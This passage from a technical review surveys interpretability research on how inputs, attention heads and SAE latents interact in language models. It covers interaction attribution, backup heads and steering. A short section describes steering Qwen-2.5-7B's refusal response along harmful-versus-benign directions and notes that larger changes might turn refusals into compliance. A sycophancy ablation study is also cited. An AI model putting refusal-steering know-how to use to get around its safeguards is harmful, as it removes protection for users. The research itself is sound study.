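| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The SPEX paper's headline result is a relative improvement in $R^2$ of about 20% on long inputs. In the longest reviews, for example, $R^2$ rises from 0.59 with single-word scores to 0.71 with the interactions that SPEX finds, which leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. On DROP, SPEX leaves between a third and a half unexplained. Running the same mask twice should give nearly the same output, so most of the unexplained variance comes from the model's behaviour and not from random error. It could come from interactions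 above order five, which SPEX cannot decode, or from very many small coefficients at lower orders, and $R^2$ cannot be used to tell which.

SPEX returned an average of 370 coefficients for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest. A likely explanation is that each word matters less in a long review, so more coefficients are too small for SPEX to detect. $R^2$ fell over the same range, so the lower count does not show that the model treats long reviews more simply. Kang and colleagues also report that SPEX recovered only about $10^{-155}$ of all possible coefficients for reviews of 512 to 1,013 words. This is weak evidence of sparsity, because with 256 bins in each wiring SPEX can return at most some hundreds of coefficients, which would be a minute fraction of $2^{500}$ whatever the model did.

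Comparison with human labels gives more direct support. For each question in HotpotQA, annotators labelled the sentences needed to answer it. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction that SPEX found was exactly the three labelled sentences. Across the dataset, its top ten interactions overlapped more with the labels than those of the third-order versions of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf.

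Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the same three tasks and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The inputs had 60 to 512 features. The model size for the question-answering tasks is uncertain because the paper's main text lists two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while the appendix lists Llama-3.2-3B.

On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX needed a tenth as many model calls as SPEX. Across the four tasks, its $R^2$ was roughly 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's. The gap widened with more masks, because LASSO levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving. More data cannot improve an additive explanation once it has the best single-feature scores, so the widening gap is good evidence that interactions contribute to the output.

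About 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set of boosted trees on reviews and captions. For the reviews, which had at least 256 words each, this is fewer than one coefficient per word. But this compares the coefficients with the trees rather than with the language model, so the coefficients also miss anything the trees failed to learn.

Butler and colleagues also ran a removal test. For each method, they hid the features whose removal should change the output most according to its explanation, then ran the model again. Hiding the features selected using ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than hiding those selected using LASSO. Unlike the $R^2$ scores, this test measures the model's behaviour close to its real input when only a few features are hidden.

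### How strong is the evidence for hierarchy?

ProxySPEX assumes that interactions are hierarchical. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, film reviews with DistilBERT and captions with CLIP. They ran SPEX on each input until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9 and listed the largest Fourier coefficients. For each coefficient's set of features, they calculated the share of subsets with one feature removed that were also on the list. The average of these shares, called the direct subset rate, was above 80% for every list length they tried.

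A direct subset rate of 80% is easier to reach than it sounds, because the constant term counts as fully hierarchical by definition, and so does each single-feature coefficient if the constant is on the list. For example, a list of 100 coefficients made up of the constant, 79 single features and 20 triples has a rate of 80% even if it contains none of the pairs inside those triples.

A second measure in the paper's appendix, the staircase rate, largely rules out this possibility. It is the share of listed sets that one can build from the empty set by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. In the example above it would also be 80%, but Butler and colleagues found rates close to 100%. The staircase rate is also the more relevant measure, because greedy trees need only one such path to each interaction. A third, stricter measure requires every subset to be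 on the list. It was lower and fell as the list grew longer, which suggests the hierarchy is less complete among weaker interactions.

SPEX does not search for hierarchy, so this result is not built into the method. However, it is biased toward low orders because its decoder can correct fewer wrong signs as the order rises. It is therefore most likely to miss isolated high-order terms. Requiring $R^2$ to exceed 0.9 limits how much these terms can affect the output under random masks, but up to a tenth of the variance can remain unexplained.

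The evidence also comes from two small models that do not generate text. On DROP, SPEX at its standard setting never exceeded an average $R^2$ of 0.67. Butler and colleagues report no subset rates for the Llama tasks, but ProxySPEX beats LASSO on them, which indicates that some of the interactions are hierarchical. This result cannot show that the rest are too, because greedy trees overlook non-hierarchical interactions.

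Butler and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by building two functions from ten random sets of five features. The hierarchical function has random Fourier coefficients on the ten sets and all their subsets, up to 311 in total. The other function, which they call the synthetic peak, has them only on the ten sets. Boosted trees fitted the hierarchical function far better than LASSO, a random forest or a small neural network did, but they fitted the synthetic peak poorly, even though it has about a thirtieth as many terms.

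A user would notice this failure from a low $R^2$ on new masks, because the isolated parity that the trees miss changes the output on half of all random masks. The hierarchy assumption is most dangerous when the missed interaction has little effect on random masks but a large effect on the actual prompt.

### Testing every mask on about ten words

Lou and colleagues tested 16 open models, the largest of which have about 14 billion parameters, on 20 text samples from financial datasets and 20 from Wikipedia. In each sample, they chose ten meaningful words as features, left the other words visible, and ran all 1,024 possible masks. The value function was the log-odds of a single next token.

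They then described the results with AND and OR terms. Ten words allow about 2,000 such terms, of which between 50 and 150 were salient for a typical prompt. Together, the salient terms closely reproduced the model's output on every mask. Zhang and colleagues, who studied fine-tuning in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, report the same range and find that fewer than ten pieces of text are often enough for a faithful explanation. Neither paper gives the threshold for calling an interaction salient, so the counts are hard to compare with others.

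*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It covers 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions. The features were the words of the question and the answer options. Qin and colleagues rescaled the interactions so that the strongest had size 1 and counted those above 0.1 as salient. The strongest 3% to 5% of all interactions reproduced the outputs with little error. For a 13-word question like their main example, 3% is still about 490 interactions.

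Part of this sparsity comes from the fitting procedure, which looks for a sparse mix of ANDs and ORs. Lou and colleagues also allowed part of each output to be treated as noise, up to 1% of the difference between the full and empty prompts. Even so, reducing 1,024 measurements to 50 to 150 terms is real compression. The result is better evidence of sparsity than SPEX provides because it doesn't depend on a search that might have missed something, but it covers only ten words at a time.

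Leaving the other words visible can also make an interaction's order look lower than it is. Suppose a 30-word prompt contains an AND of twelve words, and a researcher chooses ten of the 30 at random as features. On average, the ten will include four of the twelve. The other eight are always visible, so the AND appears to have order four. The effect appears at full strength, which is an advantage over random masks of the whole prompt, but its order is wrong. Treating sentences as features can also understate the order, because an interaction among twelve words in the same sentence then has order one.

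### Are the high-order interactions noise?

Lou and colleagues found many high-order interactions but argue that most resemble noise. When they compared two models on the same prompt, the models shared between 2 and 22 interactions per prediction, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one model. The shared interactions were stronger, had lower orders and mostly raised the probability of the predicted token. The unshared interactions had higher orders and largely cancelled each other out. Between pairs of more recent models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the net effect on the prediction, a larger share than between older or weaker models. If this trend continues, low-order interactions should account for even more of the output in frontier models.

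The fine-tuning experiments support this view. When Zhang and colleagues predicted tokens using only the interactions that survived fine-tuning, which were mostly low-order, they got a lower test loss than when they used the interactions that had disappeared.

High-order coefficients are also the least reliable measurements. If each output has an independent error of 1% of the prompt's total effect, a Möbius coefficient of order ten has an error of about 32%. Some of the apparent noise may therefore come from the method rather than the model.

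But interactions that cancel on one prompt can still matter on another. Suppose one AND interaction adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. They cancel when all the words in both are present. If an edit removes a word that belongs only to the first, the output falls by 3. Dismissing both as noise would leave this change unexplained.

Qin and colleagues measured how much interactions change after trivial formatting edits to a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". When the edit changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign, and at most 7% kept both their sign and roughly their strength. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions reversed sign or changed in strength by more than a factor of two. An explanation of the model's answer to one prompt may therefore not hold for another prompt with the same meaning.

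In these experiments, low-order interactions were the most stable and high-order ones the least. Interactions were more stable in larger models than in smaller ones from the same series, but nearly all of the improvement was at low and middle orders. Scale therefore seems to make simple interactions more stable without eliminating complex ones, at least up to 72 billion parameters.

### Why some papers report strong "high-order" interactions

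Other research appears to contradict the finding that low orders dominate. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, found that neural networks, mainly image classifiers, have strong interactions at low and high orders but weak ones at middle orders. Researchers were still reporting this "interaction bottleneck" in December 2025.

Most of the conflict comes from terminology. In these papers, "order" means context size, the number of other visible features. For a pair of features $i$ and $j$ and a context $S$, the interaction is

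$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=f(S\cup\{i,j\})-f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\cup\{j\})+f(S)=\sum_{R\subseteq S}I(R\cup\{i,j\}).$$

Deng and colleagues measure the interaction between two features and average it over all contexts of a given size. Because each measurement concerns only two features, a strong result at a large context size does not mean that many features interact at once.

If a function has only pairwise interactions, the sum on the right reduces to one term, so $\Delta_{ij}$ is the same in every context and the profile is flat. A bottleneck therefore requires some interactions of order three or higher, but order three is enough. Suppose a function of twelve features has a Möbius coefficient of 1 for one pair and −0.2 for each of the ten triples that contain it. The pair's interaction is +1 when no other features are visible, 0 when five are, and −1 when all ten are. Its strength is high at both ends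 and zero in the middle, although no interaction exceeds order three.

Averaging can produce the same shape. With twelve features, a pair has one context of size zero, one of size ten and 252 of size five. If the sign of the interaction varies irregularly between contexts, the average over 252 contexts is about 16 times smaller than a typical value. The weak average at middle sizes may then come from cancellation rather than an absence of interactions.

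The bottleneck still matters for interpreting SPEX and ProxySPEX. The Fourier coefficient of a pair is a quarter of its average interaction over all contexts. With 100 features, nearly all contexts have between 40 and 60 other features visible, the range where Deng and colleagues found the weakest interactions. In the real prompt, all 98 other features are visible. If language models have the same bottleneck, random half-masking underestimates how strongly words interact in the full prompt.

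Checking this would take fairly little compute. To measure every pairwise interaction on the full prompt, a researcher needs the original output, the output with each feature hidden and the output with each pair hidden. For 100 features, that takes 5,051 runs, about as many as ProxySPEX uses at its largest setting.

### What a high $R^2$ can hide

An explanation with a high $R^2$ can still fail badly on the full prompt. In an invented 50-word prompt, twenty words each add 0.1 to the output and another twenty each subtract 0.1. The last ten form an AND that adds 1 when all ten are visible. On the full prompt, the forty separate effects cancel out, so the AND produces the entire output of 1.

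Now hide each word with probability one half. A word with an effect of 0.1 adds $0.1^2/4=0.0025$ to the variance, so the forty words together add 0.1. The AND is complete on only one mask in 1,024. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{1024}\left(1-\frac{1}{1024}\right)\approx 0.001.$$

An additive explanation that gets the forty words right and ignores the AND has an $R^2$ of $0.1/0.101$, or about 0.99. On the full prompt, the best additive explanation predicts roughly 0.01, while the true output is 1.

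The table shows how the problem grows with the size of the AND. In every row, the AND has an effect of 1, and the explanation omits it but captures everything else perfectly.

| Words in the AND | Complete masks among 5,000 | Variance from the AND | $R^2$ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 625 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 156 | 0.030 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.990 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.00003 | 0.9997 |
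| 20 | 0.005 | 0.000001 | 0.99999 |

Butler and colleagues measured $R^2$ on 1,000 masks per input. In a random set of that size, there is a 38% chance that no mask keeps all ten words of a ten-word AND. An explanation that omits that AND could then still score an $R^2$ of 1.0.

High $R^2$ scores are good evidence against large isolated parities, which affect half of all masks, but almost no evidence against large ANDs. The low-order results of SPEX and ProxySPEX have the same limitation because they describe a model's behaviour on half-hidden text, where a large AND has almost no effect.

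A different choice of masks would reveal the AND. If each word stays visible with probability 0.9, all ten words in the AND are visible on 35% of masks, or about 1,740 out of 5,000. The best additive explanation's $R^2$ then drops from 0.99 to 0.65, which is a clear sign that it is missing something. Hiding one word at a time is even simpler. It takes 50 runs, and the output falls by 1 whenever the hidden word is one of those ten. This identifies the words but cannot distinguish an AND from ten separate effects.

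Light masking has the opposite weakness. An OR of ten words changes the output only when all ten are hidden. This happens on one mask in 1,024 when half the words are masked, but on only one in ten billion when 10% are masked. No single masking rate suits both functions. Researchers could sample at several rates and report a separate $R^2$ for each, and also report the error on the full prompt. An average over all rates could again hide a poor fit at some of them.

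### The effect of unnatural text

Random masking also produces text that models rarely encounter in training. Kang and colleagues replaced hidden words with a token that normally stands for an unknown word, so a 400-word review would contain about 200 of these placeholders. BERT-style models typically train on text with only about 15% of the words hidden, and models like Llama normally train on complete text.

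Masking could distort the measured interactions in either direction. A model may respond irregularly to unfamiliar input, which adds many small interactions that play no part in how it processes ordinary text. Or masking may destroy the grammar and context that some interactions need, so that the model relies on isolated cues like "excellent" and appears more additive than it is. The question-answering tasks have a further problem, because DROP questions often depend on a few numbers in a passage and most random masks hide at least one of them. The value function then partly measures how likely the model is to guess its original answer from fragments.

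Using another placeholder, such as the baseline vector of Lou and colleagues or the model-specific mask tokens of Qin and colleagues, changes the distortion but may not remove it. None of these choices is clearly correct, so it would be useful to repeat an experiment with several of them and keep only the interactions that appear every time. Interactions change a lot when a prompt's formatting changes, so many might not appear with every placeholder.

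Replacing words with plausible alternatives would keep the text natural, but it would no longer measure the effect of removing a word. Swapping "excellent" for "terrible", for example, measures the difference between the two words. Masking only 5% to 10% of words is a more modest improvement. Most sentences remain readable, and interactions that need most of the prompt can still take effect. The resulting explanation applies only to small edits, but the lightly masked prompts are closer to the inputs that a deployed model receives.

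## Experiments that ablate internal components together

Most circuit research ablates components one at a time, so its results predict joint effects only if the individual effects add up. Researchers test this by ablating several components together and comparing the effect with the sum of the individual effects. The prompt stays intact, which avoids the unnatural text that masking produces, but later layers may receive unnatural activations. Researchers also have to choose which components to include, because a language model has thousands of heads and an SAE can have millions of latents. The experiments described here that fit a function to many subsets include between 8 and 96 components.

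### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to three groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B: the first three, layers 14 to 16, and the last three. Each group has 96 attention heads. For each of 5,000 random subsets of a group's heads, they kept that subset intact, ablated the group's other heads, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They also scaled up the combined output of the remaining heads in each layer. For example, if 16 of a layer's 32 heads remained, they doubled the output.

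They then fitted LASSO and ProxySPEX to the same runs and used each surrogate to decide which heads to prune. On 111 new questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were consistently more accurate than those pruned with LASSO, and they also beat the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Since both surrogates were fitted to the same data, this is good evidence that interactions between heads affect the model's answers.

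In the fitted surrogates, interactions had much more Fourier weight in later layers than in early ones, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use one another's output, so they must interact through later computation or through the measurement itself.

The measurement itself creates some interactions. Because of the scaling, each head's contribution depends on how many other heads in its layer remain. Accuracy also creates interactions because it has a threshold. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 logit and two heads each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Removing either head leaves the answer correct, but removing both makes it wrong, so the heads form an OR even though their effects on the logits add exactly. These effects don't obviously explain the growth with depth, but they make it hard to tell how much of the interaction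 comes from the model.

### Backup heads

The best-documented interactions between attention heads come from one task in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang et al. (2022) studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 heads, including three "name movers" that copy "Mary" to the output. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages from other prompts, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%, because eight other heads, the "backup name movers", took over the copying.

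Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was complete. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results, which were close for ten random sets and for sets containing one functional class of heads. A greedy search, which added heads one at a time to maximize the difference, found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit gap. The random ablations had therefore made an incomplete circuit look complete. The sets that exposed the problem mixed heads with different functions, so a researcher would have been unlikely to choose them in advance.

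*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network, so dropout cannot be the only cause. Ablating one attention layer led another layer to make up for part of the loss. Most ablations affected only a few later layers, which is evidence against the view that every layer depends strongly on every other.

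A model can also compensate for an ablation without backup heads. GPT-2 Small has negative name movers, heads that lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When the name movers are ablated, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text across several model families. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it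 exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

Normalisation may account for about 30% of this repair. Removing a head usually shortens the activation vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. The resulting interactions are dense, even if most are pairwise. Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons, but the sets differed between prompts.

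### Finding components that matter only after a failure

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show why single-component patching misjudges components whose importance depends on others. The measured effect includes the component's interactions with the rest of the model. In the GPT-2 circuit, such components therefore either disappear from the results or look more important than they are.

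Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based only on a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can distinguish a fully dormant backup head from an irrelevant one, because the two can have the same values for all three. Their method, CoAx, ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. It then ranks candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows.

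Let $\delta(M)$ be the change in the model's logits from ablating the set $M$, let $P$ be the primary set and let $u$ be a candidate. The change in the candidate's effect is

$$\delta(P\cup\{u\})-\delta(P)-\delta(\{u\})=\sum_{\emptyset\ne R\subseteq P} I(R\cup\{u\}),$$

where $I$ is a Möbius coefficient computed over sets of ablated components. With three primary heads, the sum covers seven interactions: three pairs, three triples and one of order four. CoAx measures their total without testing each one, but it cannot show which orders contribute.

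In GPT-2 Small, removing the three name mover heads reduced the logit gap from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backup heads had 1.9 times the summed effect of removing each head individually. CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Applying AtP* before and after the removal did almost as well, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact and ablated models.

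Gong and colleagues checked that normalisation did not explain the result. When they fixed the denominators at their original values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the ranking improved. They also froze CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs after removing the name movers, which reduced the logit gap by a further 0.90.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests of four mechanisms, CoAx's ranking agreed with independently measured repair in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads CoAx selected to a circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next induction heads, a stronger control, in only five of the eight. CoAx also needs a known set of primary heads to remove, so a researcher can't use it when two groups of heads can each perform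 the whole task and neither group is known.

Induction heads continue a repeated passage, as in the earlier "Aunt Sally" example. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads together removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's gain from seeing a passage repeated, depending on the model. The smallest losses, both under 5%, were in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, so five heads can look nearly irrelevant when many others do similar work.

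Four models showed the opposite pattern. The separate effects of ablating the five heads and ablating the rest of their larger community added up to far more than the effect of ablating the whole community at once. Adding up the effects of separate ablations can therefore underestimate or overestimate the joint damage, even for the same behaviour.

The output measure again affects the result. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) covers three types of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating the ten top-ranked heads together produced 0.96 times the sum of their individual effects for one type and 1.27 to 1.48 times for the other two. But these effects were measured with KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions that grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If ablating either of two heads changed the logits by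 the same small amount, and these changes simply added, ablating both would produce a KL divergence about twice the sum of the individual ones. The higher ratios are therefore weak evidence of interaction inside the model.

Whether an interaction appears may also depend on the ablation method. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports non-negligible interactions between components in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In all five of its test cases, patching a circuit had a clearly different effect from setting it to zero.

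### Combining SAE latents

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how far later layers depart from an additive response to SAE latents. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents at one layer and token position. They remove different subsets of these latents from the activation, then run the rest of the model.

Their SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR, is the share of variance that the best explanation of order $r$ leaves unexplained. Over uniformly random subsets, it is

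$$\mathrm{SAR}_r=\frac{\sum_{|T|>r}F(T)^2}{\sum_{|T|\ge1}F(T)^2}.$$

$\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is therefore one minus the $R^2$ of the best additive explanation, and $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is what remains after adding all pairs.

The main experiments tested three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on six simple behaviours, including subject-verb agreement, factual recall and comparing numbers, for a total of 18 settings. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues tested 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. They fitted their models on 256 of these and evaluated them on the other 128.

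Adding up single effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variance, as the median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ was between 0.015 and 0.082 across the 18 settings. These figures slightly understate additivity because they include errors from fitting on a limited sample. Adding pairs raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs from 0.978 to 0.996 and improved it in every setting. Replacing the pairs with an equal number of random triples made predictions worse in all 18 settings.

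### How much of the additivity comes from the SAE?

Ma and colleagues compared the SAE's latents with rotated versions of them. A rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures that span the same space and have the same sum. The original latents had a lower median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ than the rotations in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the rotations. For comparing numbers in the same model, they were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

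This supports using SAE latents as units, since later layers combine them more additively than arbitrary mixtures. But an additive explanation of the rotated versions still captured 82% to 98% of the variance, so most of the additivity in these experiments does not depend on the dictionary. It may only show that the later layers respond smoothly to changes of this size. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ fell in eight of nine settings.

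Additivity also usually increased in later layers. $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons, including from 0.27 at layer 8 to 0.06 at layer 24 for factual recall in Mistral-7B. The rotated versions usually showed the same decline, probably because fewer layers remain to combine the latents. The 18 main settings all used fairly late layers, so they overstate additivity across the whole model.

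This seems to conflict with the growth of head interactions in later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but the experiments differ. Butler and colleagues removed about half the heads in three layers and measured accuracy, while Ma and colleagues changed one position in one layer and mostly measured logits. Either difference could change the trend, so the two results do not settle whether interactions generally grow or shrink with depth.

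### Steering with several latents

The additive model did much worse in a steering experiment, in which Ma and colleagues added directions to Llama-3.1-8B instead of removing them. They used 16 published SAE directions, each in a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations. The value function was accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The additive model's rank correlation with the measured accuracy was 0.587, and adding pairwise terms raised it to 0.779.

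The additive model explained about 36% of the variance and the pairwise model about 61%. Higher-order interactions could account for the rest, but so could the irregular steps in accuracy as individual questions change from right to wrong. The directions were also spread over 16 layers, so early changes could alter the effects of later ones. Ma and colleagues did not separate these causes. Even so, the result is a warning that steering directions tested separately may have different effects when used together.

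### What stays fixed

The experiments that remove latents hold everything except the 16 chosen latents fixed, including all other latents, the SAE's reconstruction error and the activations at other token positions in that layer. This leaves the original activation unchanged when nothing is removed, but the experiments can't detect interactions between the chosen latents and anything held fixed.

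An AND between a chosen latent and one that wasn't chosen looks like an effect of the chosen latent alone, and an OR between them can make the chosen latent look irrelevant. We can therefore infer little from a low $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ about how the chosen latents combine with the rest of the activation.

Random subsets also give little weight to large ANDs, as they do for inputs. If a behaviour required 10 of the 16 latents, there would be a 69% chance that none of the 384 subsets kept all 10.

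### When to add interaction terms

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli treats all these experiments as one measurement problem:

$$y=Ax+w.$$

Each row of $A$ gives how strongly one intervention changes each component, $x$ contains the unknown effects, and $y$ contains the measured responses. For example, an intervention on heads 2 and 5 measures $a_2x_2+a_5x_5$. The remainder $w$ contains everything the sum leaves out, including interactions, curvature and sampling error. It depends on the interventions, since larger changes usually produce more error from curvature.

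More measurements cannot recover a term that the model of the response leaves out. Suppose the response is $c\,a_1a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the changes to two components. Whether $c$ is 0 or 100, changing either component alone has no effect, and both gradients at the starting point are zero. These measurements therefore cannot identify the pair's effect. Erramilli proves this for pure pairwise effects in general. The same reasoning applies at higher orders. For example, single and pairwise measurements cannot identify a pure effect of three components.

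Adding a column to $A$ for each product $a_ia_j$ makes pairwise interactions detectable, but 64 components then need 2,080 columns. In an artificial test with only four nonzero terms, two of them pairs, Erramilli recovered the pairs using 64 to 72 combined interventions. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 interventions. The additive methods had an $R^2$ below 0.5 even with 256 measurements.

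Erramilli's rule for choosing a model of the response is:

1. Choose the components, prompts and intervention size that matter for the intended use.
2. Fit an additive map, using gradients if they are available.
3. Test it on new interventions of the intended size. If the errors are mainly a matter of scale, correct them with a few fitted factors.
4. Add pairs if the remaining error is above the noise level and pairs reduce it reproducibly on new interventions.
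5. If a systematic error remains, try different components.

The last step matters because the choice of components can change an interaction's order, as it does with merged SAE latents. Erramilli tested this on transformers compiled from known programs, one of which detects an A followed by a B. An additive map was exact when one component represented the finished detection. When the only components were "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B", the additive map explained about half the variance, and adding pairwise terms made it exact.

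### Interactions between groups of heads

Erramilli applied the rule to the GPT-2 name task, using the three name movers, eight backups and two negative name movers as groups, and the additive map failed. On average across eight prompt variants, removing the name movers reduced the logit gap by 0.30, while removing the negative name movers increased it by 2.27. Removing both groups should therefore have increased the gap by 1.97, but the actual increase was 0.14. The difference of 1.83 is larger than the interaction between name movers and backups, which averaged 1.08. The interaction between name movers and negative name movers was the larger of the two in all eight variants, whether Erramilli replaced head outputs with averages or with zero.

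| Terms in the map | $R^2$ on new subsets |
|---|---|
| Separate group effects only | 0.752 |
| With name movers × backups | 0.774 |
| With name movers × negative name movers | 0.887 |
| With all three pairs of groups | 0.907 |

The backup interaction barely improved predictions because few subsets removed most of both groups, although it is large when both are gone.

The three pairwise terms also left an interaction among all three groups unexplained, which measured 0.32 with average outputs and 0.60 with zeros. An interaction between two groups can involve more than two heads. The one between the three name movers and eight backups could involve up to eleven, and group ablations cannot show how many are required.

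### A refusal response that looked additive

Erramilli reached the opposite result for refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open chat model. The value function compared the log-probabilities of four ways to begin a refusal with those of four ways to begin a helpful answer. The interventions moved activations along eight directions that separate harmful prompts from benign ones, each in a different layer. Erramilli fitted the maps at strengths 0.5 and 1.0, then tested them at 0.75 with new prompts and combinations.

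The calibrated additive map had an $R^2$ of 0.983. Adding all 28 pairs raised it to 0.984 but slightly increased the average absolute error. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from −3.6% to 5.7%, so the experiment detected no benefit from pairs but did not rule out a gain slightly above Erramilli's preset 5% threshold. The additive map was sufficient under the rule.

The result may depend on how small the measured effects were. The reported errors and $R^2$ imply that the effects had a standard deviation of about 0.036. If this is in ordinary log-probability units, a typical intervention changed the odds of refusal by only a few percent. Almost any smooth function looks additive over such a small range. Turning a refusal into compliance could require much larger changes, and the additive map might fail for those. The measurement also covered only the start of the answer and did not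 include generated text.

### How far the low-order results extend

The additive share of the response varied widely between experiments that fitted both kinds of map:

| Components and behaviour | Additive $R^2$ | $R^2$ with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, comparing numbers, Llama-3.1-8B layer 8 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| SAE latents, comparing numbers, Llama-3.1-8B layer 21 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Steering directions, MMLU-Pro accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.61 |
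| Three groups of heads, name task, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Contrast directions, refusal, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Except in steering, single and pairwise effects together explained at least 90% of the variance. This is good evidence that low-order maps can predict the effects of joint interventions on a small set of components, at the tested sizes and on simple tasks.

This is weaker evidence about whole models because researchers chose the most active latents, heads from a documented circuit, or directions that already separated harmful prompts from benign ones. Components that matter only in large combinations would rarely meet these criteria. By contrast, Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to look for sets that would break the explanation. They found large failures that random subsets had missed, even though the model had only 144 heads.

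## Tests of whether internal representations are sparse

Ablating SAE latents together shows how a given set of latents combines, but not whether those latents were good units to begin with. They are good units only if the model's internals are sparse, and researchers use that word for three different claims:

- Sparse activations: only a few units are active on any one token.
- Sparse circuits: a few units are enough to produce a given behaviour.
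- Sparse interactions: a few terms are enough to describe how the units jointly affect the output.

None of these claims implies the others. If 20 of a million latents are active on a token, the activations are extremely sparse, but the output could still depend on those 20 in any way, with up to about a million Fourier coefficients. Conversely, if every number in an activation is nonzero and the output is a weighted sum of them, the activations are dense but there are no interactions. Methods that search for joint effects need interactions to be sparse, but most of the evidence is about the sparsity of activations and circuits.

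### What the dictionaries leave out

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation. The part it predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. Part of the linear error disappears as dictionaries grow, and they attribute that part to absent features, meaning concepts that a larger SAE would learn.

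The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude with the number of active latents held fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat. Larger SAEs also did worst on the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, larger dictionaries alone will not remove the error.

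Linear and nonlinear SAE error differ modestly. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size, so the model uses information that the original SAE discards.

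The error's nonlinear dependence on the activation does not show that concepts interact. An SAE limited to 60 active latents has to drop weak concepts, so a concept may appear in the reconstruction when it is strong and in the error when it is weak. That switch is nonlinear even if the model's concepts simply add. Consistent with this, the nonlinear error was smaller in SAEs with more active latents. A better algorithm for choosing latents barely reduced the nonlinear error, but it was held to the same number of latents, so it also had to drop concepts.

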